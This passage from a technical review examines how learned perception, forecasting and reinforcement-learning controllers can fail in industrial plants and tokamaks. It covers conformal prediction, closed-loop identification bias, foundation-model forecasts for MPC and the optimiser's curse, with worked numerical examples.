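Dean and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic images and in a driving simulator. Controllers designed using the condition stayed near the training data, while standard designs that treated the perception error as ordinary noise drove the system away from it until perception and control failed. They also show that for some systems the condition is no stricter than necessary, because if *G* is larger, an error function with the same *S* can destabilise the loop.

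The weak point is *S*, which nobody knows in advance. The proposed method estimates it by sampling densely around each training point and adding a margin to the steepest error slope found. The margin depends on another smoothness constant, which the engineer has to assume. The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At ten values per variable, the tank, with one state variable, needs ten samples around each training point, while a plant with 41 would need 10⁴¹. Many of those variables may not affect a given reading, but the engineer has to know which ones to leave out. The basic analysis also assumes that the sensor's input is a fixed function of the plant's state. If a probe gets dirty, its error changes even though the plant's state hasn't, and the measured *S* no longer applies.

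### Accuracy against robustness

Many controllers blend each new reading with a prediction from a model. The Kalman filter, the standard method, chooses the blend that minimises the mean squared error for a given noise level. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) proves that if a linear estimator is already as insensitive to changes in sensor noise as its accuracy allows, making it more accurate also makes it more sensitive. Among such estimators, the Kalman filter is the most accurate and the most sensitive. For a stable plant, the least accurate and least sensitive is one that ignores the sensor altogether.

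Suppose, for example, that a quantity loses a tenth of its deviation each minute and receives random disturbances of 1 centimetre, and that the sensor noise is also 1 centimetre (all figures in centimetres are standard deviations). The Kalman filter gives the new reading a weight of 0.6 and has an error of 0.77 centimetres. A more cautious filter, with a weight of 0.4, has an error of 0.86 centimetres. If the sensor noise doubles and nobody retunes the filters, the errors rise to 1.35 and 1.19 centimetres respectively. The more cautious filter is more accurate once the noise exceeds about 1.3 centimetres.

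Al Makdah and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a vehicle following a set path, and again when they replaced the idealised noise with camera errors from clear and rainy weather in a driving simulator. An engineer who picks the estimator that scores best on plant records may therefore get the one that degrades most when conditions change.

The paper's title claims more than the theorem proves, because the theorem covers only noise that changes in strength. The lower weight helps little against a bias. In the example above, a 10-centimetre bias shifts the estimate by 9.4 centimetres with the Kalman weight and by 8.7 with the lower one. For the tank, whose level does not return to normal by itself, any weight above zero lets the estimate shift by the whole bias.

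### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts error bounds around a model's output without assuming a particular noise distribution. The engineer computes the model's error on *N* held-out cases with known answers, sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The next error will be no larger than this value with a probability of at least 1 − ε. For example, with 99 laboratory checks of a soft sensor that estimates level and ε = 0.1, the bound is the 90th smallest error. If that is 4 centimetres, the true level lies within 4 centimetres of the next estimate with at least 90% probability.

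The guarantee holds only if the new case comes from the same source as the held-out ones, and only as an average over cases. A soft sensor that reports every minute with 90% coverage can miss the true value 144 times a day, and all of those misses could fall within a single two-and-a-half-hour period of abnormal operation.

A closed loop can break the first requirement by itself. If engineers calibrate a sensor on data from one controller and then use the resulting bounds to change the controller, the plant visits different states and the calibration no longer applies. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in robot navigation. A four-legged robot crosses a room full of chairs, using a pre-trained model that draws boxes around obstacles. The planner treats everything outside the boxes as free once the robot has a clear view of it, so a box that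 is too small can cause a collision.

They calibrated the system on 400 simulated rooms. For each room, they checked the model's boxes from 2,000 possible robot positions and recorded the smallest enlargement that would cover every visible chair from every position. Because the worst position determines this enlargement, it does not depend on the route the planner later chooses. At ε = 0.15, the boxes had to grow by 0.75 metres. A comparison method that averaged over positions enlarged them by only 0.05 metres.

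With the worst-case method, the robot had no collisions in 100 new simulated rooms, and 90% of its trials in 30 physical layouts were safe. With the averaging method, it misjudged free space in every physical trial and hit a chair in half of them. The worst-case method's larger boxes reduce the usable space in a 1.8-metre-wide passage to about 0.4 metres, and in simulation the robot reached its goal slightly less often.

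One experiment changed only the planner. Dixit and colleagues raised the weight on the remaining distance to the goal from 1 to 10.

| Calibration | Planner weight | Rooms with a misdetection | Rooms with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over positions | 1 | 54% | 14% |
| Average over positions | 10 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst position | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst position | 10 | 2% | 0% |

The obstacle detector's error rate rose by ten percentage points between the two averaging runs, although the detector and its calibration stayed the same. The researchers attribute the rise to the robot visiting states that were less like the calibration data, and they measured a larger mismatch. But with 100 rooms per run, chance alone could explain the rise. Collisions fell, and chance is a less likely explanation for that, so the perception error rate was a poor guide to how often the robot hit something.

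A process plant could borrow the worst-case idea by treating each start-up as one case and recording the soft sensor's largest error during it, but the number of start-ups would limit the coverage it could claim. Texas City's tower had 19 start-ups in the five years before the accident. Using the largest error on record as the bound, that would support a coverage of at most 95%, and a claim of 99% would need 99 start-ups. However many start-ups are recorded, the bound may not hold if an instrument has since begun to drift.

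### Detecting a wrong reading

The most direct check on a measurement is a second instrument, but if two sensors disagree, the controller can't tell which is wrong. With three, it can use the middle reading, which limits the effect of a single faulty sensor however large its error. This works only if the sensors fail independently. At Texas City, three level transmitters of the same type, set from the same data sheet, would have shown the same wrong level. The level sight glass there had been too dirty to read for years, and leaking isolation valves had held up repairs to both the glass and the transmitter. A safety review had nevertheless cited the transmitter and its alarm as grounds for ruling out an overfilled tower.

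Instruments based on different physics are less likely to fail together. A 48-metre column of this liquid exerts roughly 2.6 to 3.2 bar at its base, compared with about 0.13 bar for the 2.4 metres on the display. A gauge comparing the pressures at the top and bottom of the tower would have shown that the level was far above 2.4 metres, even with a badly wrong density setting.

Other checks compare a reading with the value that the rest of the plant implies. The difference, measured minus expected, is called a residual. A mass balance provides one, because the amount of liquid in a vessel must change by inflow minus outflow. At Texas City, the meters showed about 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving it. CSB concluded that the outflow figure was false and that probably nothing was leaving. Even with that false figure, the displayed flows implied that the tower was gaining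 more than 600 barrels an hour while the level reading was falling. The control system showed the two flows on separate screens and did not calculate a balance. These figures strengthen Neve's claim that tracking the material could have exposed the fault, since the check would have worked despite a second faulty instrument.

Mass balances are much worse at detecting slow faults, because small flow-meter errors add up. In the tank, the balance can catch a sudden half-metre error in the level reading but not the same error spread over a month. The controller's command is often better evidence of a slow fault. Suppose the tank drains under its own weight, so the flow through a given valve opening grows with the square root of the depth. At a true level of 2.5 metres, the valve needs to be 11% less open than at 2 metres to pass the same flow. If the sensor still reads 2 metres, that reading and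 the valve position imply an outflow of 0.89 cubic metres a minute, while the flow meter reads 1. An alarm set to a 3% difference would respond once the level was about 12 centimetres too high. The alarm can't identify the cause, because a worn valve that lets more liquid through would produce the same difference.

Energy balances work in the same way. Heating 1 cubic metre of water a minute by 20 °C takes about 1.39 megawatts. If the outlet thermometer reads 2 °C low, integral action increases the true temperature rise to 22 °C. The displayed temperature is then at its setpoint, but the heater draws 1.53 megawatts, 10% more than that reading would require.

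A machine-learning model can supply the expected value where no simple equation exists, but masking makes its training data misleading. In records from a well-controlled plant, the displayed level is nearly always at its setpoint, so a detector trained on that signal alone will classify a masked fault as normal. The detector also needs the valve position, flows and temperatures. If engineers keep retraining a soft sensor against a drifting instrument, it will learn the drift, and the residual between the two will disappear. Both problems arise without an attacker, who could also forge several readings so that they agree.

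Every residual also needs an alarm threshold. If a residual's normal scatter follows a bell curve and the system checks the residual once a minute, a threshold of three standard deviations gives about four false alarms a day. Averaging 100 independent readings cuts the scatter to a tenth and reveals much smaller biases, but the average takes 100 minutes to respond fully. That is fast enough to catch a drift that develops over a month, but a frozen reading needs a separate, faster check.

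## Prediction: why an accurate forecast can misguide a controller

A model can forecast a plant's measurements accurately and still be wrong about how the valves affect them. In the records of a well-run, steam-heated vessel, for example, the temperature returns to its setpoint a few minutes after every disturbance. A model trained on those records learns to predict that return, but the prediction holds only while the controller keeps adjusting the steam valve.

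*Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control* (Amria, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes observational forecasts, which predict what will happen under the present controller, from interventional ones, which predict what would happen under a different command. Observational forecasts are enough for an operator trend display, but MPC needs interventional ones because it compares many command sequences, most of which the present controller would never have issued.

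### Two models that fit the same records

Let *x* be the vessel's temperature error in degrees Celsius and *u* the change in the steam valve's opening, in percent. From one minute to the next,

$$x^+ = a\,x + b\,u.$$

Suppose the true values are *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5. A tenth of any error then disappears by itself each minute, and each extra percent of valve opening adds half a degree. The controller applies *u* = −*Kx* with *K* = 0.8, so

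$$x^+ = (a - bK)\,x = 0.5\,x.$$

The error in the records halves every minute, so *a* − 0.8*b* = 0.5. This is one equation with two unknowns, and every pair of values that satisfies it fits the records equally well. The table gives four such pairs. Its last two columns assume a new controller that picks the command predicted to remove the error within a minute, and leaves the valve alone if the valve has no effect in the model.

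| *a* | *b* | What the model implies | New command | Real error a minute later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | The true plant | −1.8*x* | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | The valve has no effect | 0 | 0.9*x* |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | Opening the steam valve cools the vessel | 0.2*x* | *x* |
| 1.3 | 1.0 | Errors grow without control | −1.3*x* | 0.25*x* |

With a controller designed from the second model, an error of 10 °C is still 5.9 °C after five minutes, whereas the old controller would have reduced it to 0.3 °C. With the third model, the error never shrinks. The fourth model is also wrong, but it happens to give a better controller than the old one. Testing on held-out records would not distinguish the models, because those records come from the same loop. More data or random disturbances would not help either, because *u* is always the same multiple of *x*.

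The two models tie exactly only because this controller is so simple. If an engineer changed *K* to 0.4 for an hour, the true error would shrink to 0.7*x* each minute, while the second model would still predict 0.5*x*. A delay in the controller can also distinguish the models, if the engineer knows that the delay is in the controller and not in the plant. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) points out more generally that closed-loop data may not determine parameters that open-loop data would. Whether these parameters can be found depends on what the engineer knows about the plant and controller, and on which inputs can be varied independently.

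Even without an exact tie, feedback can bias the estimate. In steady state, each extra percent of valve opening warms this vessel by 5 °C. But when cold feed lowers the temperature, the controller opens the valve further, so the records pair lower temperatures with wider openings. A straight line fitted to the settled values has a slope of −1/*K*, or −1.25 °C per percent, which is the inverse of the controller's rule instead of the plant's response. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that fitting closed-loop records as if they were open-loop can fail to identify the true plant even with infinite data, because the noise affects both the output and, through the feedback, the input. According to *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013), most standard algorithms in one large family of methods for fitting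 linear models have the same problem.

### Persistent excitation and its cost

*Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) describes the usual remedy as an external reference or a probing signal. The engineer adds a test signal *r*, independent of the measurements, so that *u* = −0.8*x* + *r*. The true vessel then follows *x*⁺ = 0.5*x* + 0.5*r*, while the model in which the valve has no effect still predicts 0.5*x*. After a test move of 1%, that prediction is off by half a degree.

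A plain fit may remain biased even with the test signal added. Suppose the disturbances would give an uncontrolled vessel's temperature a standard deviation of 10 °C, and the test moves have a standard deviation of 1%. The line through the settled values then has a slope of −1.15 °C per percent, which still has the wrong sign. The engineer can instead divide the covariance of temperature and test signal by the covariance of valve opening and test signal, which gives the correct 5 °C per percent. Statisticians call the test signal *r* an instrumental variable. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses an injected signal in this way to remove closed-loop bias.

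Commands are persistently exciting if they vary enough, and independently enough, to reveal the plant's response. For the vessel, this means the recorded pairs of *x* and *u* must not all lie on one line. Plants with more unknowns need richer signals. Amria and colleagues add that the signal must cover the frequencies that matter in use and, for a nonlinear plant, the relevant range of amplitudes and operating conditions. The response must also stand out from the disturbances.

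Such variation makes the temperature less steady. If random disturbances of 1 °C hit the vessel every minute, test moves of plus or minus 1% let engineers estimate *b* to within about 0.1 after 100 minutes, but they also raise the standard deviation of the temperature from 1.15 to 1.29 °C. Operators who keep the setpoint three standard deviations below a safety or quality limit must therefore lower it by another 0.4 °C during the test. Moves of 0.2% would hardly disturb the vessel, but the same precision would take 42 hours.

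One test may not be enough if the plant changes. Adaptive controllers often give old records less weight so that the model can follow such changes, but this also discards information from the last test. Nguyen (2026), in *A Numerical Investigation of Indirect Adaptive Predictive Control with Structure-Informed Nonlinear Regressors*, points out that such forgetting only reweights past data and creates no new excitation.

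### Foundation models and heat pumps

Amria and colleagues tested whether large pretrained forecasters have this problem. A time-series foundation model is trained on many unrelated series and then forecasts a new one from its recent history, without retraining. Chronos-2, the main model in the study, also accepts planned future commands as input, which makes it a candidate for MPC. On measurements from a real house, Chronos-2 forecast room temperature and heat-pump power better than a linear model fitted to the same history.

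The main experiments used 191 simulated houses with heat pumps, representing seven European countries and construction dates from the 1910s to the 2010s. The researchers used 131 houses for training, 30 for validation and 30 for testing, with a different weather year for the tests. The command was the setpoint for the heat pump's supply water temperature, and the quantity to predict was room temperature over the next 24 hours.

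The test of interventional accuracy used 240 sets of seven matched probes. The probes in a set shared the same building, context, starting state and weather, and differed only in their future commands. One probe kept the original MPC commands. Four shifted them by a constant −6, −2, 2 or 6 °C, and two added or subtracted an irregular series of steps with an amplitude of 6 °C. The simulator then calculated each plan's true effect on the room.

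For each time step, let Δ*y* be the difference between a probe's true temperature and the average over the seven probes, and Δ*ŷ* the same difference in the model's predictions. The response gain is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\sum \Delta\hat{y}\,\Delta y}{\sum (\Delta y)^2},$$

summed over all sets, probes and time steps. If every true difference is 1.2 °C and the model predicts 0.3 °C, the gain is 0.25. A gain of 1 means that the predicted response has the right overall size, and a gain above 1 means that the model overstates it. Subtracting the average removes any error common to all seven probes, so a constant bias does not affect the score. The vessel model with the ineffective valve would have a forecast error of zero under the old controller and a gain of zero.

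Given 21 days of ordinary MPC operation, Chronos-2 predicted the room temperature accurately under the original commands, but its forecast did not change when the researchers raised the planned supply temperature by 6 °C. A longer context reduced the foundation models' forecast error but did not improve their estimates of how a changed command affects the room temperature. The linear model recovered a substantial part of this effect from the same data. Amria and colleagues expect its form to be very close to the simulator's dynamics, an advantage it might not have in a strongly nonlinear plant.

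They then replaced the MPC commands in the context with irregular steps lasting one to six hours, at amplitudes of 1.5, 6 or 24 °C. The gain rose with both the amplitude and the length of the context, and approached 1 only with the largest steps and 21 days of data. Below that, the foundation models underestimated the response. The linear model had the best gain over most of the range but could not be fitted reliably to short contexts. Forecast error under the original commands increased with excitation. An engineer who chose the context with the lowest forecast error would therefore have chosen the one that gave the model the least information about the heat pump.

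Most plant operators would not accept tests this harsh. The steps replaced the controller's commands, so nothing regulated the room temperature for up to three weeks. Operators would have to keep the feedback running and add smaller moves to its commands, as in the vessel example, and the study's gain figures do not cover that case.

Fine-tuning (further training on data from other buildings) reduced the need for excitation. It worked better with excited data than with ordinary MPC records, and helped most when the researchers also supplied moving averages of the command over 30 minutes, 2 hours and 8 hours. This version recovered a substantial response from a single day of context, even with little or no excitation. But with unexcited data, its gain stayed well below 1 however long the context was.

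In a smaller experiment, the models controlled 17 of the test buildings for two days each. The score in the table is energy use in kilowatt-hours plus ten times a measure of discomfort, so lower is better. "Excited" refers only to the context at the start.

| Model | Ordinary context, 2 days | Ordinary context, 5 days | Excited context, 2 days | Excited context, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 365 | 179 | 500 | 162 |
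| Chronos-2, no fine-tuning | 224 | 318 | 209 | 226 |
| Chronos-2, fine-tuned | 171 | 175 | 172 | 145 |
| Fine-tuned, with moving averages | 141 | 146 | 138 | 146 |

The best version did about equally well with and without an excited context, which is unexpected given the gain results. Amria and colleagues suggest that the planner supplied its own excitation, because it searched partly at random and its commands then entered the context. They did not test this explanation, and they say that the experiment does not establish a direct link between response gain and control performance. The differences are also uncertain because the experiment used so few buildings. For example, with five days of ordinary context, the best version beat the linear model by 33 points, with a standard error of 14.5.

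The evidence from a real building is even more limited. The test used 131 days of records from a house in Trondheim, with the planned supply temperature shifted up or down by 6 °C. The forecasts from Chronos-2 and the linear model changed little when the models had a short context, and responded to the shift only when they had more history. Nobody carried out the shifted plans, so we can't know whether those responses were right.

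### How forecast errors accumulate

A controller that plans an hour ahead with a one-minute model needs 60 predictions in a row. After the first, the model's input is its own previous output instead of a measurement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, analyse how errors grow in such a chain. If each step multiplies the existing error by at most *A* and adds a new error of at most γ, then starting from a correct value the error after *H* steps is at most

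$$\gamma\,(1 + A + A^2 + \dots + A^{H-1}) = \gamma\,\frac{A^H - 1}{A - 1},$$

where the second form requires *A* ≠ 1.

If each step adds a new error of 0.1 °C, the total error after 24 steps can reach 0.92 °C when *A* is 0.9, 2.4 °C when *A* is 1, and 8.8 °C when *A* is 1.1. These are worst cases in which all the errors point the same way. Independent random errors partly cancel, and for *A* = 1 they would typically total about 0.5 °C. An error gradually shrinks in a heated vessel (*A* below 1), persists in a tank (*A* equal to 1), and grows in a reactor prone to runaway (*A* above 1). A model that predicts one step ahead very accurately may therefore be useless for planning in an unstable reactor.

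Zhang and colleagues propose to estimate the model's latest error and add it to the next forecast. If the estimate is exact, this changes the multiplier from *A* to *A* − 1. For *A* = 0.9, the long-run limit falls from 1 °C to 0.11 °C. For *A* = 0.3, however, it rises from 0.14 °C to 0.33 °C, because the correction adds back an error that had mostly disappeared. In practice, the true error is unknown during the forecast, so a second model has to estimate it, and that model's mistakes add to the total error. The paper presents its analysis as a local argument for the design, with no guarantee for the full nonlinear system. Other forecasters predict the whole horizon in one pass, which avoids the chain of forecasts but does not show the effect of a command.

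### What fresh measurements correct

MPC interrupts this chain because each new plan starts from a fresh measurement. Errors far along the horizon still influence which plan looks best, but they do not carry over into the next plan's starting point.

*On the accuracy of the model predictive control method* (Angelov, Domínguez Corella and Veliov, 2025) bounds how far the commands and states produced by model predictive control (MPC) can deviate from those of an ideal controller with exact measurements and predictions. Let *E* be the average, over all steps, of the errors in measurement, prediction and optimisation. For one class of problems, the total deviation is at most a constant times *E*. For a second class, in which the best command jumps between its limits, it is at most a constant times √*E*, plus a term proportional to the time between measurements.

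Because *E* is an average, an occasional large error does limited damage. If one step in 100 has an error of 1 and the rest have none, *E* is 0.01 and its square root is 0.1. The theorem requires each error to stay below some threshold and the computed commands to stay close to the ideal ones. It also covers only tasks with a fixed end time, such as a batch, and its constants are unknown in general. In the paper's example, a spinning spacecraft with random disturbances and measurement errors, raising the number of measurements from 160 to 960 cut the cost from 1.32 to 0.62. The time steps in the calculation also became finer as measurements were added, which may explain part of the improvement.

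Averaging does not reduce an error that repeats. With the false vessel model, the controller receives a correct temperature every minute and each time calculates that moving the valve is pointless. A new reading corrects the model's starting point but leaves its value of *b* unchanged.

### Errors that matter to the decision

Forecast accuracy is an incomplete guide even when the model has the effect of every command right and only the disturbances are uncertain. Preciado (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control*, replaces low average error with a condition on the forecast errors that affect the chosen plan. Let *V* be the forecast, *Y* the outcome and *g* the amount by which the value of the chosen plan changes for each unit of *Y*. The condition is

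$$\mathbb{E}\left[g\,(Y - V)\right] = 0.$$

Suppose a forecaster always puts the chance of an inflow surge into a tank at 50%. The true chance is 60% when the tank is nearly full and 40% when it is nearly empty, and both situations are equally common, so the forecast is right on average. When the tank is nearly full, a surge causes a loss of 10 units through overflow. When it is nearly empty, a surge prevents a loss of 10 units by keeping the pump from running dry. The controller therefore underestimates its expected loss by 1 unit in both situations. Checking the forecast separately for nearly full and nearly empty tanks would reveal the problem, as Preciado notes of a similar example.

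He tested the idea on a simulated vehicle-like system with a position, a velocity and one of two wind conditions. A simple forecaster, trained on 20,000 episodes, estimated the probability of the worse wind without using position and velocity, although that probability also depended on them. The usual measure of calibration groups forecasts by value and compares each group with the observed frequency. By this measure, the forecaster's error was only about half a percentage point. Yet the true cost of the chosen plans was 0.123 higher than the controller's estimate, a difference of about 4% of the total.

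Preciado then fitted two corrections of equal size to 10,000 further episodes. One used the sensitivities *g*, and the other used general combinations of position, velocity and the forecaster's input signal.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Cost | Risk of crossing a position limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.005 | 3.020 | 6.2% |
| Corrected with sensitivities | 0.014 | 2.942 | 5.4% |
| Corrected with general terms | 0.020 | 2.922 | 6.1% |

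Both corrections lowered the cost but worsened the usual calibration measure. The general correction had the lower cost in all 200 repetitions with new data, but its terms happened to suit the simulated wind law, so the evidence for using the condition to test a forecaster is stronger than the evidence for using it to improve one. The two corrections also ranked differently on cost and safety, so a forecast tuned for economic performance needs a separate check on limit violations.

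The result of the test depends on how often each situation occurs. The original forecaster's error in plan value grew from 0.030 to 0.216 as episodes with a high starting velocity became more common, even though the forecaster and controller stayed the same. Using 100,000 new episodes, Preciado could certify that the error of both corrected versions stayed within 0.04 over the whole range of velocity mixes, but could not certify either version at 0.02. These certificates assume that the relation between situation and outcome stays the same, which may not hold if a new controller changes the data it receives. They also assume that the expected value of a plan is linear in the forecast quantity and, in the experiments, that the system carries out each six-step plan without replanning.

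A forecast can pass the test even when it leads the controller to choose badly. In Preciado's example, an action of size *a* has the value *ap* − *a*²/2, where *p* is uncertain. With a forecast of *p* = 0, the best action is to do nothing. Doing nothing has a value of zero whatever *p* is, so the forecast always passes, but if *p* is really 1, the controller misses a gain of one half. In Nguyen's simulations, the controllers replaced a nonlinear model with a straight-line approximation over the whole planning horizon. This could make its predictions worse than a linear model's, even though the nonlinear model was the better forecaster.

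## Decision: how optimisation and learned policies magnify model errors

An optimising controller compares many possible commands and picks the one its model predicts will work best. If the model is wrong about some commands, the controller tends to pick those the model overestimates. MPC makes this comparison at every step while the plant runs, whereas RL makes most of it beforehand, in training.

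### What MPC and RL compute

At each step, MPC takes the latest estimate of the plant's state, *x̂*, and solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) + V(x_N)$$

subject to

$$x_0=\hat{x}, \qquad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k), \qquad g(x_k,u_k)\le 0.$$

Here *ℓ* is the cost of one step, such as steam use plus a penalty for missing the setpoint, and *V* estimates the cost beyond the horizon of *N* steps. The function *f* is the plant model and *g* expresses the limits. The controller applies only *u*₀ to the plant before solving the problem again.

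RL looks for a policy π instead of a sequence of commands. In the formulation that Devarakonda and colleagues review, the plant is in a state *s*, the policy chooses an action *a*, and a reward *R* scores the result. Training searches for the policy with the highest

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The formulation assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the tank with a delayed level reading, that holds only if the policy also receives its own recent commands.

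A trained policy computes each command in one pass through a network, which can take a fraction of a millisecond. MPC takes longer and may find no command sequence that respects all the limits, but its limits are visible and easy to change. If an engineer lowers a temperature limit from 100 to 95 °C, the next MPC solution uses the new limit, whereas a policy usually needs retraining unless the limit was one of its inputs.

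### Why the chosen command disappoints

Suppose ten commands are equally good, and the model's prediction for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten predictions will be too high by 1.54 on average. With 100 commands the average overestimate is 2.51, and with 1,000 it is 3.24, so it grows as the search covers more commands. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

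The choice does no harm if the commands really are equal. But there may also be an eleventh command that operators have used for years, whose result the model predicts exactly and which is worth 1 unit more than the others. At least one of the ten unfamiliar commands will look better than it 82% of the time, and the controller will then choose a worse command. The search therefore tends to move away from conditions where the model has plenty of data.

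The effect is usually smaller than it would be with independent errors, because a smooth model tends to make similar errors for similar commands, and an error common to all the candidates does not affect the choice. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.75, the chosen command's average overestimate, relative to the average error across all the candidates, falls from 1.54 to 0.77.

The same problem arises in RL training. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the total future reward of each action, and shift the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates. Devarakonda and colleagues describe how these estimates can develop random peaks, which the policy quickly exploits. The TD3 algorithm reduces this problem by training two critics and using the lower estimate. For ten equally good actions with independent errors, this would cut the overestimate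 for the top-scoring action from 1.54 to about 0.67. The real benefit is smaller because critics that learn from the same data share some of their errors.

When a policy tries an overestimated action, even in a simulator, the critic can use the result to correct its estimate. Offline RL learns only from historical records, so it can't make this correction. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) applies offline RL to a polymerisation reactor that releases heat, to avoid the risks and costs of experimenting on the plant. The first real trial of an unfamiliar action then happens on the reactor itself, so checking the policy's actions matters more here than in ordinary RL.

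### Optima on the limit

Optimisation also pushes a plant towards its limits. If profit keeps rising with throughput, an optimiser will raise throughput until some pressure, temperature or purity reaches its permitted limit. *Real time Optimization of Industrial Processes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a typical task, which is to maximise production of a valuable hydrocarbon in a catalytic reactor while keeping the process variables within bounds.

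Suppose the limit is 100 °C and the temperature is normally distributed around its target with a standard deviation of 2 °C. A target of 100 °C would violate the limit half the time. To keep violations to 5%, the target must be 1.645 standard deviations lower, at about 96.7 °C. Halving the standard deviation would allow a target of 98.4 °C, and better control usually recovers its cost by allowing this kind of increase. With the original standard deviation, keeping violations to one in a thousand requires a target of 93.8 °C, but that figure relies on the far tail of the normal curve, where the curve fits real plant data worst.

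Choosing the plan with the best prediction can use up such a margin. Suppose a controller compares ten plans with the same true peak temperature and picks the one with the lowest predicted peak. If the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 °C, the chosen plan's peak will be at least 3.3 °C higher than predicted 40% of the time, compared with 5% for a plan chosen at random. An engineer who sets the margin from the model's average error on test data will therefore make it too small.

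Robust MPC sets the margin from a bound on the disturbances. In the steam-heated vessel, a tenth of any temperature error disappears by itself each minute. If disturbances move the temperature by at most 1 °C a minute, the error could build up to 10 °C without further corrections. A simple feedback rule that halves the error every minute would limit it to 2 °C. Tube-based MPC, a version of robust MPC, plans a path for an undisturbed vessel and uses the feedback rule to keep the real vessel within 2 °C of that path. It therefore plans for at most 98 °C, and must also keep 1.6% of valve travel in reserve for the corrections.

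Stochastic MPC allows a small probability of violation instead. If the disturbances are independent and equally likely to take any value within the same bound, a 5% allowance needs a margin of only about 1.1 °C. But 5% of the time is 72 minutes a day, which may be acceptable for a quality target but not for a limit that protects the vessel. Neither method covers an error that its bound or distribution leaves out, such as a valve effect modelled with the wrong sign.

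*Thermal stability criterion integrated in model predictive control for batch reactors* describes the economic benefit of locating the thermal stability boundary accurately. A controller that cannot detect the onset of thermal runaway has to stay far from it, which lengthens batches and lowers yields. The method adds a stability criterion to MPC so that the reactor can run closer to the boundary.

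### Policies trained in a simulator

RL needs far more trial and error than a plant can tolerate, so engineers usually train the policy in a simulator. The policy may then depend on details that are wrong in the simulator. In the simulated heated vessel, opening the valve by 1% more adds 0.5 °C within a minute. A policy that closes the valve by 1.8% for each degree of error removes the whole error in one step. If the real valve adds 1.2 °C instead, the same policy turns an error of 10 °C into one of −12.6 °C, and the swings grow.

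A common remedy is to vary the simulator's parameters during training. If the valve's effect can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.2 °C, the rule with the smallest worst-case error closes the valve by about 1.06% per degree. It leaves 37% of the error after one minute at either end of the range. On the simulator's original vessel, it performs worse than the other rule, which would leave no error. A real valve effect of 2 °C, which is outside the range, would destabilise the new rule as well.

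*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) applies the same idea to models learned from data. It trains 25 models of a fusion machine and picks a new one for each simulated run, on the assumption that the true behaviour lies within their spread. However, models trained on the same records can share an error, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are correct. The policy's simulated tests also use these models, so those tests could not reveal an error common to all 25.

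Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, uses an RL algorithm called factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP). Dynamic policy programming penalises large differences between successive versions of the policy, which limits how much a single overestimate can change the policy. Kernel functions estimate the value of a situation from its similarity to situations in the training data. The factorial part chooses each valve's setting separately. With ten valves and five settings each, the algorithm compares 50 settings instead of 9.8 million combinations, but it may miss good combinations if the best setting for one valve depends on the setting of another.

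Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials used RL on a distillation column where operators had adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. The policy had to balance level stability, waste-heat recovery and product quality. The team trained it in a dynamic simulator built from plant data, then moved in stages to autonomous operation. Plant data helps the simulator reflect the real column, but ordinary operating records may not show how the valves affect it, as with any model learned in closed loop.

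### From simulator to fusion plasma

Tokamaks, which hold hot plasma in a ring of magnetic fields, provide some of the best-documented transfers of learned policies from simulator to machine. Like reactors prone to runaway, they have a process that diverges without control and actuators with limited power. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) lists five machines on which RL has controlled the magnetic fields.

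One of these is EXL-50U, which the Chinese company ENN operates. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to keep the plasma from drifting up or down. Of 251 recent discharges (single runs of the machine), 38% had ended in a sudden loss of the plasma, and vertical drift had caused 77% of those losses.

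The researchers built their simulator from recorded discharges and first tested it with the machine's existing PID controller. In one of two test cases, the simulated plasma tended to swing widely or escape, although the real one had not. To get a better match, they had to multiply the simulated position reading by 2.3 in that case and by 2.6 in the other, and add measurement noise. This was a large correction, because scaling the reading multiplies the loop gain by the same factor.

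The policy trained on a single discharge for 100,000 steps, equivalent to ten seconds of plasma. Its reward at each step was the reduction in the absolute position error. Without discounting, the rewards sum to the starting error minus the final error. The total would therefore be the same for a plasma that swung out by 4 centimetres and came back as for one that stayed still. Discounting corrects this only partly, but training runs also ended if the plasma moved 5 centimetres from the centre.

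Xing and colleagues then simulated a different discharge, in which the plasma had to move up 5 centimetres and return. They compared the policy with PID and with a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a fixed linear rule calculated from a model. They also tested versions of LQR and RL with integral action.

| Controller | Time-weighted error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Typical coil voltage (V) |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 6.7 | 35.7 |
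| LQR | 96.1 | 37.7 |
| LQR with integral action | 9.2 | 36.8 |
| RL | 14.1 | 24.4 |
| RL with integral action | 3.1 | 30.3 |

The learned policy alone tracked the target less accurately than PID. Adding integral action cut the policy's error by almost four fifths. The reward did not penalise voltage, so the lower coil effort was a by-product of training.

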